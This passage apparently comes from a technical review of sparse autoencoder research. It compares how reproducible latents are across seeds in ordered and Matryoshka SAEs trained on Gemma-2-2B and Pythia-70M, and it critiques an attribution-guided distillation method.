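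They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The ordered SAEs had more consistent orders across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs with five fixed or random prefixes. Their early latents were also more stable, but the advantage over random prefixes disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Over the full dictionary, the ordered SAEs were less stable than both Matryoshka types. They also reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. Experiments on Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, showed similar trends with five seeds on each of two text collections. A stricter order seems to make the early latents more reproducible and the later ones less so.

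Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a small set of latents that remain useful when an SAE is retrained, using 65,536-latent dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. After each training run, they scored each latent in the shortest prefix by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to that latent's decoder direction. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score and included this "core" in every prefix of the next run. After seven rounds of retraining, the last two selections shared 197 latents.

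This is weak evidence that early latents recur on their own. Each new run started with the encoder directions of the previous core and kept them frozen during training. The core latents were also exempt from BatchTopK selection. A latent could therefore survive because the procedure preserved its direction, even if independent training would never have learned it again.

Martin-Linares and Ling checked that the core was useful by replacing it with random directions. Training drove the activity of the random core towards zero, whereas the distilled core remained in use. This is a weak test, however, because almost any direction from a trained SAE should be more useful than a random one.

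The result also depended on sparsity. In four-round trials, few core latents carried over at K values from 20 to 80, a range that includes the L0 of 40 common in other experiments. Substantial carryover appeared only at 160 and 320, and Martin-Linares and Ling used 320 for the main procedure. They write that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

Existing SAEs could be used to test whether the standard nested loss makes early latents more reproducible across seeds. Chanin and colleagues trained ten seeds for each setting of the level weights, and Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of dictionary size and L0 at selected layers. The test would pair latents between seeds and calculate stability separately for early and late positions.
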